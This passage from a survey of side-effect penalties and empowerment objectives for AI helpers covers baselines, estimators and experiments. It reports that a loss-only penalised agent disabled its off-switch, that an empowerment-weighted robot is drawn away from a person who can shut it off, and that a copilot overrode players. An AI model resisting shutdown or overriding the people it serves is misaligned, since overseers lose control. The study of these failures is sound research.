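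Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could get under the i-th function if it took action a and then acted optimally. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent earns

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

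The auxiliary functions do not have to include anything the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated functions were enough to make the agent behave cautiously. This works because an action such as pushing a crate into a corner changes how well the agent could do under many reward functions at once.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown can do more than if it had done nothing, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it. But applying the same rule to the recipient's abilities would defeat the purpose of a helper, because it would penalise increasing those abilities as much as reducing them.

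The weight λ also has to be right. Reaching the goal in these grid worlds earns 1 and ends the episode, so no auxiliary reward is available afterwards. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so the agent earns 1 − λ and never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does its job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running, using conformal methods, which set a threshold based on past errors. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method also allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values, so it could in principle use a score for someone else's options.

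The third penalty takes the form of a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that the agent will get an unknown second task once it has finished the first. Its bonus is

β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and Vᵢ(s) is γ raised to the number of steps that would take. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, since 1 − γ is the assumed probability that the task ends at any given step.

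When the future-task method uses a baseline b in a deterministic world, it replaces Vᵢ(s) with min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)). The agent gets full credit for a task it could finish as quickly as in the baseline, and no extra credit for being faster. This has the same form as the loss-only objective of Alamdari and colleagues, who showed that the two coincide if γ is 1 and the baseline is the starting state. The main difference is that the future-task method always uses the acting agent's value functions.

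A penalty on the helper's own lost options protects other agents only if they lose the same options. In the mail room, a helper that leaves the key in room 1 can go back for it at any time, so it can still reach every state it could have reached by leaving the key in the common area. Without discounting, relative reachability gives it no reason to prefer the common area, and with discounting the difference is only a few steps of walking. Yet three of the five other agents can no longer collect their packages.

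### Choosing a baseline

Any penalty for loss depends on the situation the helper compares with. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the situation in which the helper began.
- *Inaction*: the situation that would exist now if the helper had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the situation that would exist now if the helper had done nothing in the last step only.

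The starting state is the simplest baseline, but using it penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can never return to a state with sushi. With relative reachability measured against the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt.

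The same thing can happen without any baseline. In the 2020 study, an agent with the plain future-task bonus interfered with the sushi once per episode, while an agent with an inaction baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

In Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an incentive for this *interference* if, when there is no task to do, the agent could score higher by departing from the baseline policy than by following it. Their smallest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first. Both states are still available from the first, so holding the world there scores higher unless the next task is much more likely to require the second state than the first (at least 100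 times as likely when γ is 0.99).

A recipient who makes a permanent decision is in the same position. Suppose that in case A the recipient will stay for good in the room it enters. It has 2 bits of empowerment in the hall and none in the room. A helper that maximises the recipient's empowerment, or compares it with the starting state, has a reason to keep the recipient in the hall. Such a helper would similarly resist the family's decision to have a child.

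The inaction baseline avoids this as long as the recipient would have made the same choice without the helper. But it causes another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their example, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescue moves the world away from the baseline, and most versions of the penalty continue for as long as that difference lasts. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

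Stepwise inaction penalizes each action only once, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But damage soon becomes part of this baseline. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, by the next step the vase will break even if the agent does nothing. Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent took its action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from the current step on.

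Rollouts do not fully solve the problem. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Similarly, a helper that has mistakenly shut one of the recipient's doors would have no reason to open it again.

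Doing nothing can also be a poor default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no harm, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five small tests. Their full method, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, passed all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. When they penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch.

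Krakovna and colleagues also favoured stepwise inaction in 2018, but by 2020 they recommended the inaction baseline instead because of the open-door example. They argued that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when the agent shuts the door behind it. To stop the agent from breaking the rescued vase, they would keep giving the task reward for as long as the vase is intact.

Neither choice works well when the recipient's decision depends on what the helper has done. Suppose the doors of rooms 1 and 2 are shut, and the recipient is waiting in the hall to move into room 1 for good. If the helper opens that door, the recipient goes in and gives up rooms 3 and 4. If the helper does nothing, the recipient stays in the hall and could still enter either of them. Under both the inaction baseline and stepwise inaction with rollouts, opening the door therefore counts as causing a loss of options.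 A helper with a loss-only penalty would leave the door shut, even though the recipient wants it open.

Chance makes the comparison even harder. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the others. To do this, it would need to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, which an average over all occasions can't show. It is unclear how the agent could find that out except in a simulator that can replay the same chance events.

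### Combining the recipient's empowerment with the helper's own

The objectives so far protect either the recipient's options or the helper's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined the two. NPCs, or non-player characters, are the characters in a video game that the computer controls. Their companion is a helper, and the player is its recipient. At each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

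0.5 · E(player) + 0.3 · E(transfer) + 0.2 · E(companion).

The first and last terms are the empowerment of the player and of the companion. *Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later senses. It gives the companion a reason to stay where it can affect the player.

Each term affected the companion's behaviour in a small dungeon game. The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, since a dead player has no empowerment, and it avoided standing in the player's way. If it had considered only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of a room, because it has few moves in a narrow corridor. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through the corridor. When an enemy threatened each of them and the player was one hit from death, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

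The formula needed two changes. The companion looked only two turns ahead, so it did nothing about an attack that would take longer to kill the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions in the companion's model more likely to fail as a character's health declined, so that every injury lowered empowerment. The companion also assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it, so it tended to run away. To fix this, the researchers added a "trust" rule that removes player actions likely to kill the companion from its predictions.

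The tests were a few staged scenarios, and the weights came from trial and error. Guckelsberger and colleagues doubt that the same weights would work in every game. They suggest instead putting the player's empowerment first and using the other terms only to break ties. The sign of the player's term matters even more than its size. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a follow-up on enemy characters, has the NPC lower the player's empowerment while raising its own. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that someone could set the caring coefficients to harm others.

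*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies a similar combination to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require robots to avoid harming humans, to obey them and to protect themselves. Salge and Polani wanted to capture the spirit of these laws without requiring a robot to understand words like "harm". They replaced the first law with the human's empowerment and the third with the robot's own empowerment.

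In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but does not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, but only if the person is close enough to walk past within the horizon. This dependence on the horizon limits the method, which Salge and Polani acknowledge is better suited to immediate obstructions than to cases where a restriction now, such as an environmental law, prevents greater harm later.

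For the second law, they use transfer empowerment from the human to the robot, the opposite direction from the game companion. Either direction keeps the two close enough to affect each other, but a robot that maximises its own influence on a person has a reason to take control away from them. Maximising the person's influence on the robot instead gives it a reason to respond reliably to what the person does, so the person could learn to direct it with gestures.

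Raising human-to-robot transfer conflicts with the robot's own empowerment. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Transfer is higher just outside that distance because the person can decide whether the robot keeps running. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall there, because the robot loses the control that the person gains. The weights determine which effect is stronger, and any positive weight on the robot's own empowerment gives the robot some reason to keep away from the person who can switch it off.

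## Estimating the measures in large environments

Every objective so far needs a score for the recipient's options at each step of training. One can calculate this score by hand for four rooms and four buttons. In a busy kitchen or a video game, the helper has to use an estimate, and it learns to raise that estimate even where the estimate is wrong.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a small environment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates empowerment as precisely as one likes. It needs a table of p(s|a), the probability of each final state s after each action sequence a. From this it produces the empowerment of one starting state, together with the probing distribution that achieves it. Salge and colleagues set out the steps:

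1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Calculate how often each final state would occur overall, p(s) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a).
3. For each action sequence, calculate the *divergence* of its results from that overall distribution, d(a) = Σ p(s|a) · log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].
4. Average the divergences, weighting each by p(a). The result is the mutual information under the current probing distribution.
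5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power of d(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2. Stop when the average barely changes.

Suppose button 1 always leads to room 1, but button 2 has a loose contact and leads to room 2 half the time and to room 1 otherwise. If the recipient presses both equally often, it ends up in room 1 in 75% of cases. The divergence is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits for button 1 and 0.208 bits for button 2, so the average is 0.311 bits. Step 5 multiplies the probabilities of pressing buttons 1 and 2 by 1.333 and 1.155. After rescaling, they are 0.536 and 0.464, and the average divergence in the next round is 0.317 bits.

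The probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4. Both divergences are then 0.322 bits, which is the recipient's empowerment. In every round, the true value lies between the average divergence and the largest one, so the error is at most the gap between them.

The method requires too much computation in larger environments. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) estimates that it takes about Nᴷ · S² operations for N actions, K steps and S states. For a 20-by-20 room with five actions and a horizon of five steps, that is about 500 million operations. Adding one pushable box multiplies the number of states by about 400, and so the number of operations by about 160,000. Adding a helper that also takes up a cell multiplies the number of operations by about 160,000 again.

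Computing the answer for one state also doesn't help compute it for the next. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* contrasts this with ordinary value calculations, which reuse the results of neighbouring states. When the measure is computed for a recipient, the table also has to average over what the helper might do, as in the definition by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, so it goes out of date whenever training changes the helper's policy.

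The table is even longer if the recipient can react to what it sees. With five actions and two steps, there are 25 fixed sequences. If the first step can end in any of four states, there are 3,125 plans, because each plan combines a first action with a response to each of the four states.

Salge and colleagues describe an approximation called *impoverished empowerment*. It keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends each from where it ends, and prunes again. This makes empowerment feasible to compute over longer horizons, but it can discard the start of a good plan, such as a detour into a dead end to fetch a key.

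### Sampling what could happen

The helper can simulate a random sample of action sequences instead of listing them all. In a grid world with movable blocks, Du and colleagues had the helper simulate 1,000 random sequences and take the logarithm of the number of different end states. Each end state consisted of the positions of the person and the blocks. The helper did not know the person's policy or goal, and assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell.

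In a deterministic world, this sampling can only underestimate the number of reachable states, and it mostly misses those that require a particular action sequence. In an open grid with five actions, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences leads to the cell five steps north. A sample of 1,000 includes that sequence about 27% of the time. For the cell ten steps north, with a horizon of ten, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. A room that the recipient can enter only by fetching a key would usually be missing from the count, even though a person who wanted to enter it would fetch the key.

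Counting end states doesn't work well in continuous space, because almost every simulation ends somewhere slightly different. Dividing the space into bins helps, but the bin edges can distort the score. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time while the measure rounds its position to a whole number. The agent appears to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can end up on either side of a rounding boundary. Another method avoids bins by assuming a certain amount of Gaussian noise and estimating each divergence in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from simulated outcomes, but it was too slow to run in real time on a robot.

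Du and colleagues needed a much faster method, because they trained their helper while real people were using it. They simulated random actions from the current state and used the variance of the end states in place of empowerment. They call this a coarse proxy and say they put speed ahead of accuracy.

Variance can be higher for a few distant options than for many close ones. Suppose the recipient can choose between two seats 20 metres apart. If it picks each equally often, the variance of its position is 100 and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it instead chooses equally often among 11 seats in a row, one metre apart, the variance is only 10 but the empowerment is 3.46 bits. A helper that maximised variance would offer the two distant seats. Variance also depends on the units, since measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their variance by 10,000 but leaves the variance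 of an angle unchanged.

Noise also increases the variance. The total variance is the variance of the average outcome across actions plus the average variance of outcomes when the action stays the same. Only the first term reflects the recipient's influence. If a gust of wind blows the recipient 10 metres to the left or right regardless of its action, the variance is again 100, but the recipient has no empowerment. Mutual information avoids this problem by subtracting H(S|A), but the variance proxy has no such term.

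The proxy is easier to defend if noise is the same everywhere. *C-STEP* shows that in a deterministic continuous world with a little added noise, empowerment is the largest possible entropy of the outcomes minus a constant. If the outcomes follow a single bell-shaped distribution, entropy rises with variance, so entropy and variance give the same ranking. The seats example shows that the rankings can differ for distributions with other shapes.

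### Predicting the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende avoid the table in a different way. If an observer can tell from the end state which actions the agent took, the actions must have made a difference. They therefore train a neural network, the *decoder*, to predict the action sequence from the starting state and the end state. If q(a|s′, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true sequence a, then

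I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a|s′, s)],

where E is the average over many trials. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*: it cannot exceed the true mutual information, and it equals it when the decoder's probabilities are correct.

In the four-room example, suppose the recipient presses each button equally often, so H(A) is 2 bits. In case A, the button can be inferred from the room, so a perfect decoder gives the correct button a probability of 1 and the bound is 2 bits. In case B, two buttons lead to each open room, so a perfect decoder gives the correct button a probability of 0.5 and the bound is 1 bit. In case C, the bound is 0 bits. If a poorly trained decoder gave the correct button a probability of only 0.7 in case A, the estimate would fall to 1.49 bits, even though the recipient had lost no options.

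To estimate empowerment, the method must also find the best probing distribution. It alternates between improving the decoder and shifting probability towards the sequences that the decoder identifies well. With a perfect decoder and the temperature set to 1, this shift is the same as step 5 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Another network learns to produce the score directly from the starting state. The decoder predicts one action at a time, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

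Mohamed and Rezende checked the method against exact values in rooms with up to 400 states, using 20-by-20 images as input. The places with the highest empowerment matched. In a two-room environment, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, but R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates had the right order but were somewhat off in scale. An agent that only has to choose the best place to go needs only the correct order, but an objective that weighs options against a task reward also depends on the scale.

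In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on the "ant", a four-legged robot in a simulated arena. The ant should have moved to the middle, where it has the most room, but it barely moved. A second method, LatentGCE, which learns a simplified model of the world, did no better there. In a version with a ball, the ant using LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the ant could do less with it.

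Their own method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), replaces fixed action sequences with *skills*, policies that can react to events. SEE labels each skill with a random code and trains the skills so that a classifier can recover the code from the starting state and a later state. The more reliably the classifier recovers the codes, the more distinct things the agent can do from that starting state, and this reliability gives a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy then learns to move to states from which many skills work. This policy moved the ant to the centre of the arena, or to the ball when the measure covered only the ball's position.

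SEE also worked in Craftax-Classic, a game of gathering, crafting and survival in which the agent chooses among 17 actions and receives each observation as 1,345 numbers. After a billion steps without any reward from the game, the agent usually completed seven or eight of the 22 achievements. Earlier agents that explored without external rewards completed about 5.5.

The score can still be misleading. In one variant of SEE, the classifier learned to recognise tiny changes in the ant's many joints, so the estimated mutual information was high while the ant did nothing useful. In Craftax-Classic, the researchers chose to measure only the agent's inventory, because including health would have given credit for a skill that lowers health.

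SEE has so far been used only to increase an agent's own empowerment. To apply it to a recipient, a helper would have to practise skills with the recipient's body or in a simulator of it. The estimate would then reflect what a policy trained over a billion steps could do in the recipient's place, which may be far more than the recipient can do.

### Treating the world as a Gaussian channel

If a system changes smoothly, small actions have roughly proportional effects. One can then write the later state as S = TA + Z, where A lists the agent's actions over the horizon, Z is Gaussian noise, and the matrix T describes how strongly each action affects each part of the state. Communications engineers long ago worked out how to compute the capacity of this kind of channel.

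A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits T into separate directions in which the agent can push the state. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i and the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction, then

Empowerment ≈ max Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ).

Pᵢ is the *power* that the agent uses in direction i, meaning the average squared size of its actions, and the total may not exceed a limit P. Without a limit, the agent could make its actions so large that noise would no longer matter, and empowerment would be infinite. (Salge and colleagues print σᵢ without the square, which is correct only if σᵢ already stands for the squared strength.)

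The *water-filling* algorithm finds the best way to divide the power. It gives power to the strongest direction until extra power would be just as useful in the next strongest, then shares further power equally between the two, and so on. If the squared strengths in situation X are 4 and 1, the first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger direction. With a total of 2.75 units, the stronger direction gets 1.75 and the weaker one gets 1. In situation Y, both squared strengths are 2.5, so the directions always share the power equally.

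| Power limit | Situation X | Situation Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 2.75 | 2.00 bits | 2.15 bits |

The ranking of situations by empowerment changes with the power limit P, so the designer's choice of P can decide which situation a helper brings about. Salge and colleagues found that a pendulum maximising its own empowerment typically swung up and balanced upright, but stayed at the bottom when the limit was high enough.

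The calculation is fast because it needs only one decomposition for each situation. But it assumes proportional effects, which is a poor fit for many of the things a helper might do. For example, a very small push moves a recipient standing still two metres from a door by the same amount whether the door is open or shut. T is therefore the same in both cases, and opening the door does not raise the score. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the method blurs sudden gains in what an agent can do, such as when it comes within reach of a box it can push.

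Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as additional noise and repeats the water-filling for each agent in turn until the results settle. Suppose a recipient's actions contribute a variance of 3 to its future position and the noise has a variance of 1. Its empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. If the helper's possible actions add a variance of 2 to the noise, the recipient's empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits. In the paper's "altruistic" policy, the helper picks the action that gives another agent the highest empowerment at the next step, assuming that everyone else does nothing.

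*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) addresses a different mismatch. Standard empowerment-based controllers use one distribution of actions to measure empowerment and another to decide what to do, and the paper combines them. This makes sense for an agent that raises its own empowerment. A helper, however, measures empowerment over the recipient's actions but chooses its own actions, so it needs two distributions anyway.

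### Empowerment via successor representations

The methods above have to try actions that the recipient may never take. A helper can instead estimate effective empowerment by watching the recipient.

When there are few states, the helper can calculate the mutual information by counting how often each action in each state led to each later state and converting the counts to probabilities. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses this direct calculation to check EELMA, its neural-network estimator.

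Counting takes a lot of data, because chance patterns in a small sample can look like influence. Suppose the helper sees the recipient press each of the four broken buttons in case C once. Each button appears to lead reliably to one room, and the estimate averages 1.32 bits, although the true value is 0. After 100 presses of each button, the average error is about 0.02 bits. In a large environment, however, the helper may never see the same state twice.

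Myers and colleagues replace the counts with neural networks that can generalise from similar states. They call their method *empowerment via successor representations* (ESR), since a successor representation describes a situation by the states that tend to follow it. ESR trains three networks, each of which produces a list of numbers:

- φ(s, r, h) represents the current state s, the helper's action r and the recipient's action h.
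- φ′(s, r) represents the same situation without the recipient's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g.

The training data come from the helper and recipient acting together. For each moment, the method picks a state a random number of steps later. *Contrastive learning* then trains the networks to match each situation with the later state that actually followed it, among later states taken from other moments. This training makes the product φ · ψ large for true pairs and small for false ones. After enough training, φ · ψ is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely g is after this situation and these actions than in general. The product φ′ · ψ gives the same quantity when the recipient's action is unknown.

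The helper's reward is the difference between the two products:

[φ(s, r, h) − φ′(s, r)] · ψ(g) ≈ log[P(g | s, r, h) / P(g | s, r)].

The reward is high when the recipient's action made what happened later much more likely. In case A, the recipient presses button 3 and reaches room 3. The probability of reaching that room is 1 if we know which button was pressed and ¼ if we don't, so the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In case B, button 3 leads to room 1, which has probability ½ if we don't know the button, so the reward is 1 bit. The reward is 0 in case C, where the button makes no difference, and in case D, where everyone already knew which button the recipient would press.

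A single reward can also be negative, and only the average equals the mutual information. If two buttons each lead to the wrong room 10% of the time, the reward is 0.85 bits when the button works and −2.32 bits when it fails, for an average of 0.53 bits. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the helper to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. A version that considered only the immediate reward did much worse. Leaving out the helper's own action r slowed learning, especially in grids with many obstacles.

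Myers and colleagues ignore the constant because adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best. That is true if every episode lasts equally long, but if an episode ends when the recipient reaches its goal, a positive constant would reward the helper for each step of delay.

Mutual information equals the *mean* divergence between the results of each action and the average results, as step 4 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm shows. In their geometric explanation, Myers and colleagues write that it equals the *largest* divergence, which is not true in general. With the loose button and equal pressing, the largest divergence was 0.415 bits and the mutual information was 0.311. The two are equal at the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity, because every action with nonzero probability then has the same divergence and no other action has a larger one.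 At that distribution in the example, both were 0.322 bits.

The difference can be large for a recipient with settled habits. Suppose two buttons each lead reliably to a different room, and the recipient presses the second only 1% of the time. The largest divergence is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The largest divergence would rise further if the recipient pressed the second button less often. The mistake affects only the explanation, because the reward in the algorithm estimates the mean.

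### What the helper must know about the recipient

ESR needs no simulator and no formula for the recipient's policy, but it requires observing the recipient's actions, which Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation. A robot may detect that a person has moved a cup without detecting which muscles the person used or whether the movement was intentional. Yang and colleagues note that entropic choice is simpler to compute because it needs only the recipient's states. However, it counts noise in those states as choice.

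ESR also assumes that the helper and recipient observe the same state. If the recipient picks up an umbrella because of a forecast that the helper has not seen, the helper's networks will wrongly estimate that the recipient controls the weather. More generally, Salge and colleagues state that one can calculate influence from observed actions and results only after ruling out common causes. A simulator that imposes each action avoids this problem, but someone has to build an accurate simulator first.

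ESR also learns only from what happens under the helper's current policy. If the helper has always kept a door shut, ESR has no data on what the recipient would do with the door open. The helper has to open the door to find out, and a recipient who has stopped trying that door may not respond. Myers and colleagues tested the method only with simulated recipients. For text, where trial and error with real users is difficult, Ellis and colleagues use a language model's predictions instead.

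The direction of the errors also matters, because a helper will seek out situations with inflated scores. Sparse counts inflate the scores of unfamiliar situations. When a model's predictions about an action are uncertain, the estimate is usually lowered instead, because the uncertainty looks like noise. Salge and colleagues note that an agent then has trouble telling a truly random situation from one it has not yet learned about. A helper using such a model would tend to avoid unfamiliar situations, including some that would be good for the recipient.

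The table compares the methods as a helper would have to use them.

| Method | What the helper needs | What it estimates | Cost | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blahut–Arimoto | The probability of every result of every action sequence | Empowerment, to any precision | Exponential in the horizon | Any errors in the table |
| Counting end states | A simulator and the recipient's possible actions | The logarithm of the number of reachable states | One simulation per sample | Misses states that few sequences reach; counts noise as options |
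| Variance of end states | A simulator and the recipient's possible actions | The spread of outcomes | One simulation per sample | Rewards distance and noise; depends on units |
| Variational bound | Results of trial action sequences | A lower bound on empowerment | Training several networks; linear in the horizon | Too low if the decoder predicts badly; failed in larger tests |
| SEE | Practice with the recipient's body, or a simulator of it | A lower bound on empowerment with feedback | Up to a billion steps of practice | High scores for trivial differences; credits skills the recipient may lack |
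| Gaussian channel | A smooth model of the world, a noise level and a power limit | Approximate empowerment | One matrix decomposition per situation | Misses doors and other sudden changes; ranking depends on the power limit |
| Counting observed transitions | Many observations of each state and action | Effective empowerment | Little computation, but a lot of data | Too high when data are scarce |
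| ESR | The recipient's actions and a shared view of the state | Effective empowerment | Training three networks alongside the helper | Ignores options the recipient never uses; mistakes hidden knowledge for influence |

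## Experiments against helpers that are given or infer the reward

Researchers have compared helpers that measure the recipient's options with helpers trained on the recipient's own reward and helpers that infer its goal, to find out how much worse a helper does without that information. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between 2020 and 2024. All three judge a helper mainly by how well the recipient does at its task. By that measure, a helper gets no credit for creating options that the recipient never uses.

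### Freeing a person from behind blocks

In 2020, Du and colleagues put a simulated person in a grid with blocks too heavy for it to push. The person always moved greedily towards a goal square. The helper could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could move a block to any free neighbouring square. In one scenario the person started in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other it started in the centre with a block on each side. Each helper had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

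The goal-inferring helper kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. Du and colleagues gave it a list of either two candidate squares or every square in the grid, and they sometimes left the true goal off the two-square list. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Helper | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
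|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

With a short and correct list, goal inference was plainly better than raising empowerment. It never failed, and in the centre the person arrived in little more than half the time. Du and colleagues also tried a helper that knew the goal, and with it the person needed 4.1 steps in the corner. Compared with that helper, inferring the goal from a good list took 6% more steps and raising empowerment took 28% more.

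With the long list, the goal-inferring helper averages 2.27 steps in the centre, counting only the half of the trials that succeeded. That seems even quicker, but the successful trials may well have been the easier ones.

In every failure, the helper was mistaken or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. With no more moves to learn from, the helper learned nothing more, and the two stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowerment helper, which had no list of goals, avoided this. Du and colleagues point out that empowerment would also have got the other helper unstuck, because moving the block away from the waiting person raises that person's empowerment. They suggest combining the two methods.

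A better model of the person might have been enough, though. Someone who stops next to a block and stays there gives strong evidence of where the goal is. Suppose the helper thinks the goal is equally likely to be under the block or somewhere the person can reach. Suppose also that a person whose goal is under the block always waits, while anyone else pauses in only 10% of steps. After three steps without movement, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the goal is under the block. A helper that reasoned this way would move the block. The 50% success rate is therefore better evidence about one way of inferring goals than about goal inference in general.

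### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues' second experiment involved real people but had a different aim. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing site. A copilot controlled the same spacecraft. It was rewarded for landing at the site, which it could not see, and it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. One version of the copilot also earned a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random simulated continuations.

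Both copilots therefore had a task reward, and both could get some information about the goal from the player's inputs. The experiment tests whether an options bonus improves such a helper, not whether the bonus can replace the reward.

Du and colleagues first paired the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different fault. The table gives the share of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

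| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes. Without the bonus, that pilot did slightly worse with the copilot than alone. With the slow-reacting pilot, the bonus made no real difference. The game is hard, since even a pilot trained with full knowledge of the landing site succeeded only 58% of the time.

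Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues used people partly because the copilots could keep learning from them during play. They varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

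The survey gave weaker support. Players rated seven statements about each copilot on a scale from 1 to 7. With seven statements, one difference may look significant by luck, so Du and colleagues also reported p-values multiplied by seven. After this correction, only one difference had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 against 3.6), but the corrected p-value was 0.175. Twenty people may be too few to detect such a difference. The survey was therefore inconclusive about whether this kind of helper leaves people in control, which is the usual argument for it.

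Players' comments suggest why. The copilot with the bonus kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. Most players thought this was a good tradeoff, because a slow, stable lander was easier to steer to the site.

The bonus could not have protected the player's control. It measured how far the lander might travel under random actions, and the player and the copilot shared that lander, so a copilot that ignored the player would have received just as large a bonus. Something like this happened when Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight: the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A lander in the air can reach many more places than one on the ground, so the bonus worked against the player's attempt to land.

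Du and colleagues avoided this by trying weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and keeping the one that worked best, 0.001. This required knowing what counted as success. A designer who didn't know what players wanted could not have told a helpful weight from one that kept them in the air indefinitely. The experiment also didn't include a copilot given a simple bonus for flying steadily, which might have done as well.

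### Dead ends, foraging and tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helper with direct reward specification in three settings. In the simplest, the two apple worlds, a helper trained on the recipient's reward succeeded in both, and so did one trained on the recipient's choices with a long horizon and a high discount factor. But with a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper trained on choices blocked the corridor, as described earlier.

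An invented layout shows why a helper might block the recipient. A room of 5 by 5 squares has a dead-end corridor five squares long with an apple at the end, and the recipient can move one square per step or stay put. Within two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the middle of the room (3.70 bits) but only three from the end of the corridor (1.58 bits). A helper that looks two steps ahead therefore loses 2.12 bits when the recipient goes from the middle of the room to fetch the apple, and it avoids that loss by blocking the corridor's entrance.

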